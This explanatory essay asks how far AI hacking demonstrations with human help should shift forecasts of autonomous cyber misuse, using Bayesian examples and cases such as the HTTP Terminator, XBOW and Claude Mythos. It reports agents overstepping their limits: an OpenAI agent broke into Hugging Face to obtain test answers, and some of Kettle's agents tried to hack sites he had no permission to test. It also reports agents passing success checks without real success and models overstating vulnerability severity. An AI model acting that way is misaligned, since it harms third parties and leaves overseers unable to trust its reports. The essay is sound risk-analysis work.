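# How much human-assisted AI hacking demonstrations should change forecasts of autonomous misuse

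## What the question is and the terms it needs

A human-assisted AI hacking demonstration is a published attack or proof of concept in which an AI system does much of the technical work and people also contribute substantially. Security researchers, AI developers and makers of security software publish these demonstrations. Many readers want to learn from them how soon an attacker will be able to give an AI system a goal and have it complete a break-in without further help, but the demonstrations are rarely designed to test this.

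Suppose a team announces that its AI system has broken into a company's network. According to the write-up, the team picked the network, wrote the software connecting the model to its tools, and corrected the model twice when it got stuck. The break-in happened, but the model might have needed only two small corrections, or it might have achieved nothing without expert help. These two possibilities should lead to quite different forecasts.

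Real cases are just as hard to classify. At the 2026 Black Hat security conference, James Kettle, director of research at the security company PortSwigger, presented the HTTP Terminator, a system that invents new web attack techniques and tries them on live sites. In PortSwigger's *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026), Kettle calls it autonomous and reports that it confirmed roughly 700 vulnerable systems, all among targets whose owners had authorised testing through bug bounty programmes (standing invitations to find and report flaws, usually for a reward). But it followed Kettle's own four-stage research process, and he pointed it at a kind of attack he had researched for four years, so that he would recognise an old technique presented as new. Much of a leading specialist's method was therefore in the software before the first run. Kettle also found that the system achieved most when he rejoined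 the process at one stage, where each discovery suggests the next. That arrangement produced a new class of vulnerability.

### Agents and the people around them

An agent is an AI model that works in a loop, choosing actions, running tools and reading the results. An agent told to check a website for weaknesses might run a scanner, read the output and decide which page to examine next. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, uses this cycle of planning, acting and observing to distinguish an agent from a single prompt to a language model.

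The model cannot run the loop by itself. It needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a working loop. A simple scaffold passes the model's commands to a computer and keeps notes between steps. Reid and colleagues use "harness" only for the part that runs the loop. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use "scaffold" more broadly, for any additional software that helps a model perform a task. The broad sense is more useful for separating the model from everything people have put around it. The two are hard to separate from results alone because, as *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) points out in comparing three scaffolds across five models, a published score reflects both what the model can do and what the scaffold lets it do.

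Prepared help is knowledge that people supply before a run, such as a scaffold that a specialist has tailored to one kind of attack. Choosing the target and splitting the plan into steps also count, and Kettle's four-stage process is a clear example. Live steering is any decision, correction or hint that people give while the agent is running. For example, a researcher might see an agent repeating a failed approach and tell it to try another machine.

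Live steering takes up a skilled person's time in every attack, which limits how many attacks a group can run, whereas prepared help only has to be created once and can then be reused. Kettle has said he will release both the HTTP Terminator and a blueprint for other researchers who want to build their own methods into such a system. Anyone who downloads a good scaffold gets the expertise built into it without needing the expert. A demonstration that relied entirely on prepared help may therefore be closer to autonomous misuse than one that used a simpler scaffold and live steering.

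An agent's unassisted capability is what it does when given a general goal and a generic scaffold, with no live steering. Capability is separate from autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of how researchers classify agents, defines autonomy as how much an agent acts without the user's involvement, and capability as how well it performs on tests. An owner may choose to supervise a strong agent closely or let a weak one run unattended. Researchers have several ways to measure the human share of a result, but all of them require a published account that states who did what.

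Testers who remove all the help run into a different difficulty, the elicitation gap: the difference between what a test records and what the same model does with better tools, prompts or more computing. If an agent solves three tasks out of ten in a hurried test and six after its testers fix the scaffold and allow it more time, the gap is three tasks. Small handicaps can add up to a large one. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, give a simple illustration in which nine features of a test each preserve 90% of a model's performance. If the losses are independent, 0.9 multiplied by itself nine times leaves 39%. (They note that independence is a simplification, because in practice one feature can make up for another.)

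*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, says testers should enhance a model roughly as much as a motivated bad actor would, but acknowledges that there is no clear boundary because further improvement is always possible. In any assisted demonstration, the same scaffold can therefore look like human help that overstates the model's ability or like competent testing that reveals it. A reasonable way to separate the cases is by what the help provides. A tool that lets an agent read web pages removes an obstacle, whereas a note telling it which page contains the flaw does part of the task.

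Uplift is the improvement in someone's results from having AI help, measured against people without it. If novices with an AI model complete 40% of a set of hacking exercises and similar novices with only a search engine complete 25%, the uplift is 15 percentage points. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word as a main label, partly because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. Uplift can also mislead forecasts of autonomous attacks, because a model that makes a skilled attacker much faster may still be unable to finish anything alone.

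### Exercises and real flaws

Much of the evidence comes from practice settings. Capture-the-flag tasks are security puzzles in which the player must get past a defence to find hidden information, usually a short string of text called the flag. They are easy to score by checking the flag, but the player knows in advance that a flaw exists and that someone meant it to be found. A cyber range is a simulated network on which people practise or test attacks. The attacker may have to move between machines over many steps, which is closer to a real intrusion, but the designers still decide how well the network is defended and whether anyone is watching it.

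Outside the practice settings, the main distinction is between flaws that a software vendor does not know about and flaws that it has already fixed. Unknown flaws are called zero-days because the vendor has had zero days to prepare a patch. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. People find zero-days too, so the rise does not by itself measure what AI can do.

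Patched flaws stay dangerous because many organisations install fixes late. They are also easier to attack in one respect, because the vendor's announcement confirms that they exist. When the maintainers of PHP, a programming language common on websites, patched two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of purported exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and were probably AI-generated. A demonstration against a patched flaw is weaker evidence that an agent can discover flaws, but the danger to an organisation that has not installed the patch may be just as great.

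### Four things a forecast may be about

People who disagree about AI hacking are often forecasting different things. Some may be forecasting capability, meaning whether a model can complete a hacking task unaided. Others are forecasting how reliably it can do so and at what cost, whether anyone will use it that way, or how much harm will result.

A single demonstration is most informative about capability, because one success proves that something is possible. If an agent crosses a realistic network with only a general goal, a generic scaffold and nobody steering, it has shown that it can cross that network autonomously. A success with help proves only that the model and the help together were sufficient.

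Measuring reliability requires repeated trials. Reid and colleagues distinguish success under given conditions from success that recurs across trials, and the difference grows with the length of the task. If an agent gets each step of a ten-step attack right 90% of the time and cannot recover from mistakes, the whole attack succeeds about 35% of the time. At 99% a step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. A published run is a single trial, and probably not a representative one, since teams tend to publish what worked. Large totals don't necessarily show reliability either. The HTTP Terminator generated 30,000 attack vectors and confirmed about 700 vulnerable systems, but those figures don't give a success rate, because the first counts methods and the second counts targets. How much reliability matters depends on the attacker. A criminal who scans thousands of sites can accept a 1% success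 rate if attempts take little time or money, but someone who wants to get into one particular bank, where failed attempts may raise the alarm, probably cannot.

Whether anyone will use an agent in this way depends partly on the attackers, who may lack access to the best models or already have a cheaper method that works. Kettle's targets had agreed to testing, so his results are not evidence of what criminals intend, though releasing the tool could lower criminals' costs.

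A demonstration is even weaker evidence about harm. Expected harm is roughly the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the average damage from a success. A demonstration is mostly evidence about the chance of success. It may also raise the number of attempts by giving others the idea, but it provides almost no evidence about damage, which depends on things like what the victim stored and whether it kept backups. Bengio and colleagues similarly conclude that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world risk, and that the social impact of a given level of capability depends on how people use the systems and how others respond. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A demonstration may have a high ratio for a claim about capability and a ratio close to one for a claim about serious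 harm.

Strong evidence of harm can also reveal little about capability. Switzerland has confirmed its first five cyberattacks using AI agents, and The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure. These cases are direct evidence that attackers use agents and that victims are harmed as a result, but the count does not establish how much of each attack an agent could have managed alone.

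### Two opposite errors

The more familiar mistake is to credit the model with the human's work. In 2025 XBOW, an AI system for penetration testing (simulated attacks that the target's owner has authorised), topped a leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform where companies receive reports of security flaws. Its makers advertised it as fully autonomous, requiring no human input. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) objected that people had written its prompts, built and integrated its attack tools, and reviewed its findings before submission, and that the achievement belonged to humans and AI together.

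The objection is right about the tools and prompts, which are prepared help. It is less convincing about the review. XBOW's makers said their security team checked the reports to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools, which a criminal would not need to follow. The checks also filtered out false alarms, but an attacker can often identify those by trying the attack. Human work that makes a demonstration lawful or presentable should not count as work that made the attack possible.

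Mayoral-Vilches also wrote that full autonomy in security remained aspirational and might never be more than theoretical. This leans towards the opposite mistake of assuming that whatever needed help last year still needs it. In September 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*, Google had not observed a fully autonomous, end-to-end attack in the wild. About ten weeks later, as Otto reports, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described what its analysts believe to be the first. The November attack does not meet Mayoral-Vilches's definition of full autonomy, which requires a system to handle every security task, including defence, in all conditions. But attackers do not need to meet that definition, so one strict enough to exclude every existing system is a poor guide to when unattended attacks will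 begin.

Old results also mislead when papers present them as conclusions about AI in general. Gringras and Salahshoor identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. The median paper tested models that trailed the best available at the time by about 1.3 times the gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its later, higher-tier Claude Opus 4.5, and this lag was growing each year. Roughly half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. The audit did not cover security. It also did not rerun any test with a newer model, so it cannot show how many of those conclusions were wrong. It does show how easily one model's failure with a particular set-up becomes a claim that AI cannot do the task, which a forecaster may then repeat two model generations later.

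### Misuse and unintended harm

In autonomous misuse, a person who wants to cause harm gives an agent a goal and leaves it to carry out most or all of the attack. An agent can also do damage that nobody asked for. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that was asked to book a place at a gym and moved its user up the waiting list by cancelling another customer's reservation. Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction between "malicious use", which is intentional, and "malfunction", in which a system fails to operate as its developer or user intended.

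The line is harder to see when the assignment itself involves hacking. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to a test of hacking ability it was taking. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that experts disagreed over whether the agent had "gone rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, thought it had not, because it had a task and cheated to complete it. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the term was fair, because hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task. They disagree mostly about the term, since neither attributes malicious goals to the model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact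 from misaligned models* later traced the intrusion to models resorting to misaligned strategies (ones that conflict with what their developers intended) on hard tasks.

Motive hardly matters to a forecast of capability. An agent that breaks into a real company that no one chose as its target has shown what it can do, whether or not anyone wanted the result. Motive does matter to forecasts of use and harm, because misuse and unintended harm depend on different things. Misuse depends on how many people want to cause damage, which models they can obtain and how well the safeguards on those models hold. Unintended harm depends more on how many agents are running, what permissions they have and how well their operators contain them. To see the models' full abilities, OpenAI had loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking, and one of the models was unreleased. A criminal would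 normally have only public models with those safeguards in place.

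## How a demonstration should change a probability

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that new evidence should make to a forecast. It is simplest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20%, for example, is the same as odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

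The prior odds are the forecaster's odds on the claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds they should hold afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 0.25 give 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 20%.

Nobody can estimate a likelihood ratio for a vague claim such as "AI can hack companies". In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found similar vagueness in AI developers' safety frameworks, which often don't specify whether a danger threshold refers to a model used by a novice or by an expert. This section uses a more specific claim, that a particular model can break into a certain kind of company network without human help in about half of its attempts.

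### How steering weakens the evidence

In an example with invented numbers, a forecaster gives a 20% probability to the claim that a model can break into a certain type of network on its own. A security team then reports that the model broke into such a network while a specialist steered it. If the claim is true, a steered attempt would very probably succeed, so the forecaster puts the chance of success at 0.9. If the claim is false, the chance is perhaps 0.6, because the specialist could still have helped the model past the points where it got stuck. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.375, and the probability rises from 20% to about 27%.

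Now suppose the team gave the model only a general goal and a generic scaffold, and nobody intervened. The chance of success is 0.5 if the claim is true and perhaps 0.02 if it is false, which allows for luck or for help the team forgot to mention. The ratio is 25, so the odds rise to 6.25 and the probability to about 86%.

Steering raises a capable model's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9, which is less than double, and an incapable model's from 0.02 to 0.6, which is thirty times as high. The larger increase for the incapable model moves the ratio towards 1. If the specialist could have completed the whole attack whatever the model did, the ratio is exactly 1 and the forecast should not change. The table keeps the prior at 20% and the capable model's steered chance at 0.9, and varies only the chance that a steered attempt succeeds with a model that could not manage alone.

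| Chance of success if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Forecast after the success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 69% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 43% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 20% |

To estimate the first column for a real demonstration, a reader can ask how often the same specialist, with the same tools and time, would have succeeded using a much weaker model. An account of what the people did therefore often helps a forecaster more than a more impressive target does.

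### Expected results and failures

A result that the forecaster already expected should change the forecast little. The posterior probability cannot exceed the prior probability divided by the probability that the forecaster gave to the result. Someone who starts at 20% and was 95% sure that the demonstration would succeed can rise to 21% at most. In the example above, the forecaster gave the steered attempt a 66% chance of success (0.9 × 20% plus 0.6 × 80%) and the unassisted attempt only about 12%. Likewise, a forecaster who has already allowed for steady improvement in AI models should not raise the forecast again each time a new demonstration fits that improvement.

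If a success raises the forecast, a failure must lower it. A steered attempt fails with a chance of 0.1 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, which gives a ratio of 0.25 and lowers the forecast from 20% to about 6%. An unassisted failure has a ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.51, and lowers it only to 11%. Although help makes a success weaker evidence, it makes a failure stronger evidence, because a model that cannot finish even with a specialist's help is probably a long way from finishing alone. Before a steered attempt, there is a 66% chance that the forecast will move to 27% and a 34% chance that it will move to 6%, so the average remains 20%. Someone who raises the forecast after every success but ignores the failures will therefore keep raising it even when the full set of results does not justify an increase.

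A failure should count for more when the team tried harder. *When Success Rates Mislead*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that a leading model of the time solved a cryptography challenge in 1.7% of runs. At that rate, a team that stopped after 20 runs would see only failures about 71% of the time, and might conclude that the model lacked the ability. After 200 runs, the chance of seeing only failures would be about 3%. Each run cost $3.81, so 200 runs would have cost around $760. Irregular therefore recommends that anyone who reports an unsolved task state how much they spent before giving up, both on running the model and on helping it with tools or people.

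A failure can also be strong evidence about one claim and irrelevant to another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that tests may understate real-world risk when an AI system fails at something a person could easily handle. An agent that does everything except one trivial step has failed the unassisted test, but a criminal willing to take that step can still use it.

### Publishing only what worked

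The calculations so far assume that the forecaster would have heard about the attempt whether or not it succeeded, but often only successes become public. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each team has a 0.3 chance of succeeding if the claim is true and a 0.1 chance if it is false. If a forecaster picks one team in advance and that team succeeds, the ratio is 3, and a 20% forecast rises to 43%.

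But suppose that ten teams tried independently and the forecaster learns only that at least one succeeded. If the claim is true, the chance that all ten fail is 0.7^10, or about 0.03, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.97. If the claim is false, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.65. The ratio of 0.97 to 0.65 is about 1.5, which raises the forecast only to 27%. With thirty teams, the ratio would fall to about 1.04, because at least one team would almost certainly succeed whether or not the claim is true.

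The full record could reverse the conclusion. If the forecaster learns that exactly one of the ten succeeded, the ratio is about 0.31 and the forecast should fall to 7%, since a capable model would probably have produced more successes. Three successes out of ten would give a ratio of about 4.6 and a forecast of 54%. A successful team's announcement might be identical in both cases, so the forecaster also needs to know how many others tried and how many succeeded.

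Information about criminals has similar gaps. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) wanted data on both failed and successful attacks, but found that attackers disclose little and mostly mention what worked. Victims sometimes stay silent to protect their reputations, and they cannot report intrusions they never noticed. Jackson and colleagues add that security companies may exaggerate particular threats to sell their products, and recommend combining several kinds of source. The direction of the overall bias is therefore less certain for crime than for research, where the missing results are mostly failures.

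### Several demonstrations on one model

Forecasters can multiply likelihood ratios only if the results are independent of each other both if the claim is true and if it is false. Five independent assisted successes, each with a ratio of 1.5, would have a combined ratio of about 7.6 and raise a 20% forecast to 65%.

Five demonstrations on the same model are rarely independent. The teams may use the same public scaffold, choose targets with the same weaknesses and learn from one another's reports where the model needs help. Once the first team has succeeded, the others will probably succeed whether or not the model could manage alone. If each later success has a chance of 0.95 when the claim is true and 0.9 when it is false, the combined likelihood ratio for all five is less than 1.9, and the forecast rises to only 32%. A test that removes the shared help would be more informative than a sixth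 success of the same kind.

### Whether one success is an existence proof

Some readers will object that this arithmetic is unnecessary because one success proves that a thing is possible. They would say that a demonstration in which an AI system breaks into a network settles the question, regardless of how many attempts came before it or who helped.

A demonstration proves a capability only for whatever carried out the break-in. If a specialist steered the model, that was the specialist and the model together, and the demonstration doesn't show whether either could have done it alone or whether each needed the other. If the team prepared help in advance but didn't steer, the demonstration proves what the model can do with its scaffold and instructions, which an attacker can reuse if the team publishes them.

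The argument is most persuasive when no human steered the AI, because even a rare success may then be cheap to repeat. Irregular calculates the cost per success by dividing the total cost of all runs by the number of successes. The cryptography challenge with the 1.7% success rate cost $224 per success. A harder challenge, which involved moving between machines and exploiting a known flaw, succeeded in 4.16% of runs and cost $965 per success. Many criminals could afford either sum. Irregular argues that tasks like these should count as practically solved for an attacker who has plenty of targets and little to fear from failure.

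Steering changes this calculation. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a specialist's help raised the success rate on the cryptography challenge tenfold, to 17%, but took two hours per run at $100 an hour. Each success would cost about $1,200, more than five times as much as before, and take nearly twelve hours of the specialist's time. An attacker with one valuable target might be willing to pay that, but someone hoping to attack thousands of companies probably could not.

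### Whether assisted success means a short wait

A defender of the existence proof can accept all this and reply that models will soon not need the help. If a model needs two corrections today, its successor may need none, and forecasters usually care more about the coming year than about the present.

The reply is about a different claim, and the same demonstration can have a higher ratio for that claim. The 80% probability in the original example that the model can't manage alone can be split into a 20% probability that some model will manage within a year and a 60% probability that none will. Suppose a steered attempt has a 0.9 chance of succeeding if unassisted success is less than a year away, and a 0.5 chance if it is further off. The average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is the 0.6 used before. The assisted success then raises the forecast for unassisted capability within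 a year from 40% to about 55%, while the forecast for unassisted capability now rises only from 20% to 27%, as before.

The reply has some force, but how much depends on the gap between 0.9 and 0.5. If specialists can get almost any model through the attack, success with their help does not distinguish models that can nearly do it alone from those that are years away. To find out, researchers would need to give successive models the same tasks, with and without a fixed amount of help, and record every intervention. They could then measure how long unassisted success usually takes to follow assisted success. They would have to include tasks on which unassisted success never followed, or selective publication would make the wait look too short. Growth in time horizons shows how quickly agents are reaching longer tasks, but not how far ahead of them an assisted team can get.

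Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, describe Anthropic's attempts to have its models write working exploits for a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total and took place in a test environment without some of a modern browser's protections. Its successor, Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April 2026, produced 181 working exploits for the same flaws. This is good evidence that a task can go from barely possible to routine between one model and the next, but weaker evidence about how soon human help becomes unnecessary, because only the model changed in the comparison, not the amount of help. Halstead and Righetti also point out that Anthropic's results with Mythos came from expert teams with very large computing budgets, whereas they were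 concerned with what moderately skilled attackers could do.

### Models that turn test results into probabilities

Researchers have tried to replace invented numbers like those above with estimates from specialists. This is difficult because a high score on a hacking puzzle does not tell defenders what to do differently, as Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. Their team at Google DeepMind estimated costs instead. They derived seven typical attack patterns from more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, looked for the stages that are most expensive for human attackers, and designed 50 challenges to test whether AI could make those stages cheaper. The results show where attacks may become more common but do not give a probability.

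Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts for probabilities in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. Their pilot study covered one step of an attack on a large American company, in which a criminal group tries to create and deploy malware. The researchers gave the experts a baseline success rate of 25% without AI, then showed them five tasks from Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag puzzles. The fastest human teams had taken between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve these tasks. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success with an AI model that could solve that task but nothing harder. They revised their written estimates after discussing them. The estimates were 30–35% with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model able to solve the hardest tasks.

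That last range is wide largely because two discussion groups disagreed. One reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them greatly. The other thought that real malware development involves many connected problems that puzzles leave out, and that few criminals know how to get good results from a model. The experts also made different assumptions about whether "can solve" meant once or consistently. Only seven people answered every question, and the researchers discarded the answers of two participants who had misunderstood the task. The researchers concluded that more puzzles of the same kind would not settle the disagreement. They would prefer experiments that measure uplift directly, and combinations of tests whose weaknesses are independent.

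The later study by Murray, Quarks and colleagues extends the method to nine complete attack scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Its formula for expected harm is the one given earlier, with the number of attempts split into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes in a year. The chance of success is itself a product:

P(attack succeeds) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 given step 1) × P(step 3 given step 2) × …

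The chance of success at each step also depends on the hardest test task the AI model can complete. These chances multiply, so doubling any one of them doubles the chance of the whole attack. The chance has the most room to rise at steps where attackers usually fail, so a demonstration that AI can do a step attackers already find easy should hardly change the overall probability.

The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), requires experts to estimate every factor at five levels of AI capability, with a range of uncertainty around each estimate. Nine human experts did this for one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. For the other eight, the researchers had a language model simulate five experts. Late-2025 AI increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. In the ransomware scenario, the only one where the two groups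 could be compared, the human experts predicted much larger increases than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

Halstead and Righetti come closest to asking what a forecaster should conclude from a given test result. In 2025 they asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) for the probability that a data-destroying worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. They also described a hypothetical study which finds that freely downloadable AI models without safeguards enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop "elite exploits" with three months of full-time work. These exploits can spread through widely used software without anyone clicking on anything. Given this hypothetical result, the median expert's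 answer was 41%, 3.5 times the baseline, and the median superforecaster's was 15%, three times the baseline. Only 8 experts and 13 superforecasters took part in that round.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey on biological risk, found a similar pattern. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI models reached several hypothetical capabilities, including matching a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

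Such a result should usually multiply an existing forecast by less than 3.5, because the baseline in the worm survey assumed that AI would not improve further, and few people's forecasts assume that. If someone already thought the test result had an even chance of appearing, their forecast would lie midway between the experts' baseline of about 12% and their forecast of 41% given that result, and the news would multiply it by only about 1.5. The experts' absolute estimates also deserve caution. When Halstead and Righetti asked for expected annual damage from all such worms, the median baseline answers were $10 billion and $15 billion, although the historical record suggests roughly $1 billion. They considered the answers implausible and gave more weight to their other methods.

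None of these cyber models yields a probability of autonomous misuse. In each, people still run the attack, and AI improves their chances or lets more of them try. A forecaster applying these estimates to an unattended agent would need the probability that the agent can also do what those people do, which assisted demonstrations leave uncertain.

Jackson and colleagues recommend using Bayesian networks to improve such models over time. In these diagrams, each variable's probability depends on the variables leading into it, so new evidence about one variable changes the estimates for the rest. Researchers could give a network only the information available before a known attack and check whether it would have predicted what happened. They could test a network that included the amount of human help in the same way, if reports of real attacks recorded how much help there was.

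## Demonstrations by security researchers and what the people in them did

Each published demonstration covers one team using particular models on targets it chose. The team usually doesn't measure what it would have achieved without the models. A demonstration can still show which parts of an attack a model carried out, if the published account includes what people supplied beforehand and what they did during the run.

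### An attempt to automate the invention of attacks

James Kettle's *Can AI do novel security research?* (August 2026), a study of the HTTP Terminator, is one of the fullest of these accounts. Kettle treated an idea as only a lead until it had worked on someone else's live site, because models easily produce original ideas that fail in any realistic setting.

Kettle first tested how inventive the models were with little help by checking whether they could come up with a technique he had developed over years of research but never published. The best OpenAI and Anthropic models of the time never did when given a general question about the problem. When he narrowed the question and ruled out a less useful answer, they succeeded 5% of the time. He then added a hint, an older technique of his based on the same principle, and the success rate fell back to zero because the models focused on the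 wrong part of it. Shortly before publication he tried again with newer models, and the hint raised the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 30%. Kettle doesn't say how many times he ran each version, so these percentages may be imprecise. Still, because the same hint lowered the older models' success rate and raised a newer one's, it is risky to assume that human help inflates every model's results by a similar amount.

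Simply asking the model for new attacks also went badly, because the output was rarely new and much of it looked like Kettle's own published work. He built a process that gave the model thousands of short passages from technical standards as inspiration. He also wrote software that tried the resulting ideas on about 30,000 websites and recorded which ideas worked. The system could then generate and test ideas without him. The most productive idea exposed more than 200 sites, including an American bank's. It came from a line in a standard that Kettle says he would never have paid much attention to.

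Kettle spent more time on the agents that turned these weaknesses into complete attacks. At first they made the mistakes of badly trained beginners, and better instructions did not fix this, so he redesigned their tools to prevent the mistakes. To check whether an attack had succeeded, he wrote code that the agents could not edit. The agents found ways to pass this check without a real success until he closed the gaps. After that, he reports, the system produced no false positives. He also made changes to stop the agents from hesitating, and some then became so reckless that they tried to hack sites he had no permission to test.

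Human direction mattered most at the stage where one finding leads to the next. At this stage, Kettle found a previously unknown flaw in Apache Traffic Server, a widely used web product, after examining odd results by hand and repeatedly changing what the software looked for. When he tried to automate the stage, the model made useful small connections but missed larger ones he could see. However, the automated version proposed the idea behind the new class of vulnerability, which Kettle recognised and validated. He believes neither he nor the model would have found it alone.

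PortSwigger's full version of the paper credits the system with autonomously inventing and proving many small variants, one new attack pattern and one new way of exploiting such weaknesses. The credit for the pattern is debatable. Two of Kettle's collaborators had broken into a server that the system should have flagged as vulnerable, and while investigating why it hadn't, Kettle found a bug in his own test software. Once he fixed it, attacks that the model had invented months earlier began to work, including the new pattern. The model had needed no help to invent them, but nobody would have known they worked without the human investigation.

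Kettle does not name the affected banks, identify the models that ran the main system or say how many hours he spent on it. His employer, PortSwigger, has a commercial interest in the conclusion that AI works best with specialist tools and expert judgement. Hughes (2026) writes in *Can AI invent new attack techniques?*, on the company's site, that the research helped shape Burp AT, PortSwigger's AI product for security testers. However, Kettle has now published the system's source code, so others can inspect how much of his expertise it contains.

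It is less clear how far the result extends to other kinds of attack. Kettle considers automatic evaluation the most important component of such a system, and he advises researchers who want to avoid competing with AI to pick topics where automatic evaluation is extremely difficult. His success is therefore better evidence about attacks that software can test easily and repeatedly than about attacks such as a slow intrusion in which the attacker gets one attempt.

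### Mythos according to its developer and its users

Anthropic made broader claims in April 2026 about Claude Mythos Preview, which it had released only to selected organisations. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to.

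Anthropic's clearest example is a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that gives an attacker complete control of a server. Anthropic says the model found and exploited it "fully autonomously", meaning with no human involvement after the initial request. Staff had chosen FreeBSD, supplied its source code and used a simple scaffold that assigned different files to parallel copies of the model. The result comes close to unassisted capability as defined earlier. An outside company had shown that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance. This is a rare case in which the same task went from assisted to unassisted success, but it is only one task, and Anthropic chose to highlight it.

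People contributed more to some of the other results. For certain browser attacks, the model built the first stage alone, and Anthropic's researchers then worked with it to make the attack more severe. Several thousand scans of the Linux kernel found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the model could not turn any of them into a working remote attack. Carlini and colleagues also say that engineers without security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning, but they don't say how many of these overnight attempts failed.

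Claude Mythos produced the much-quoted 181 working Firefox exploits in 250 trials, a success rate of 72%, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. The model had five attempts at each of 50 flaws. Each trial started from a known crash, so the model did not have to find the flaw.

Outsiders could check little of this at the time, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic withheld the details. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports so that readers could later confirm that those reports had existed. Its contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. But Help Net Security reported that 14 of 27 findings had the wrong severity rating, and that the model had overstated the severity of 13 of those. The samples may not be comparable,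 because Anthropic sent its contractors the bugs it already considered most severe.

In May, early users of Mythos and OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 models began to publish their experiences. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reported that security companies consistently got the best results when experienced researchers guided the models and checked their findings. Palo Alto Networks found 75 bugs, compared with its usual five to ten a month, but about 30% of the models' findings were false. Cisco wrote that a frontier model's claims were wrong often enough to make "unreviewed output worthless".

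Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the file-transfer tool curl, received a Mythos report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. In daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), he writes that his security team spent hours on them and found only one real vulnerability, of low severity. He concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing. But curl was an unusually hard target, because other AI tools had already prompted 200 to 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months. Someone else ran the scan, so Stenberg could not try other prompts or follow up a promising lead. His experience is reasonable evidence that Mythos added little to those earlier tools on well-examined code, but weaker evidence about what it would find in ordinary software.

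XBOW, the penetration-testing company whose claims of autonomy Mayoral-Vilches had disputed, assigned ten experts to the model. Ziegler (2026), in *Mythos for Offensive Security*, reports that the model missed 42% fewer known web flaws than Opus 4.6 did, and 55% fewer when both models could read the site's source code. It was weaker at confirming that a flaw was exploitable, and it tended to exaggerate the practical importance of its findings. Anthropic quoted XBOW's praise in its summary of partners' results.

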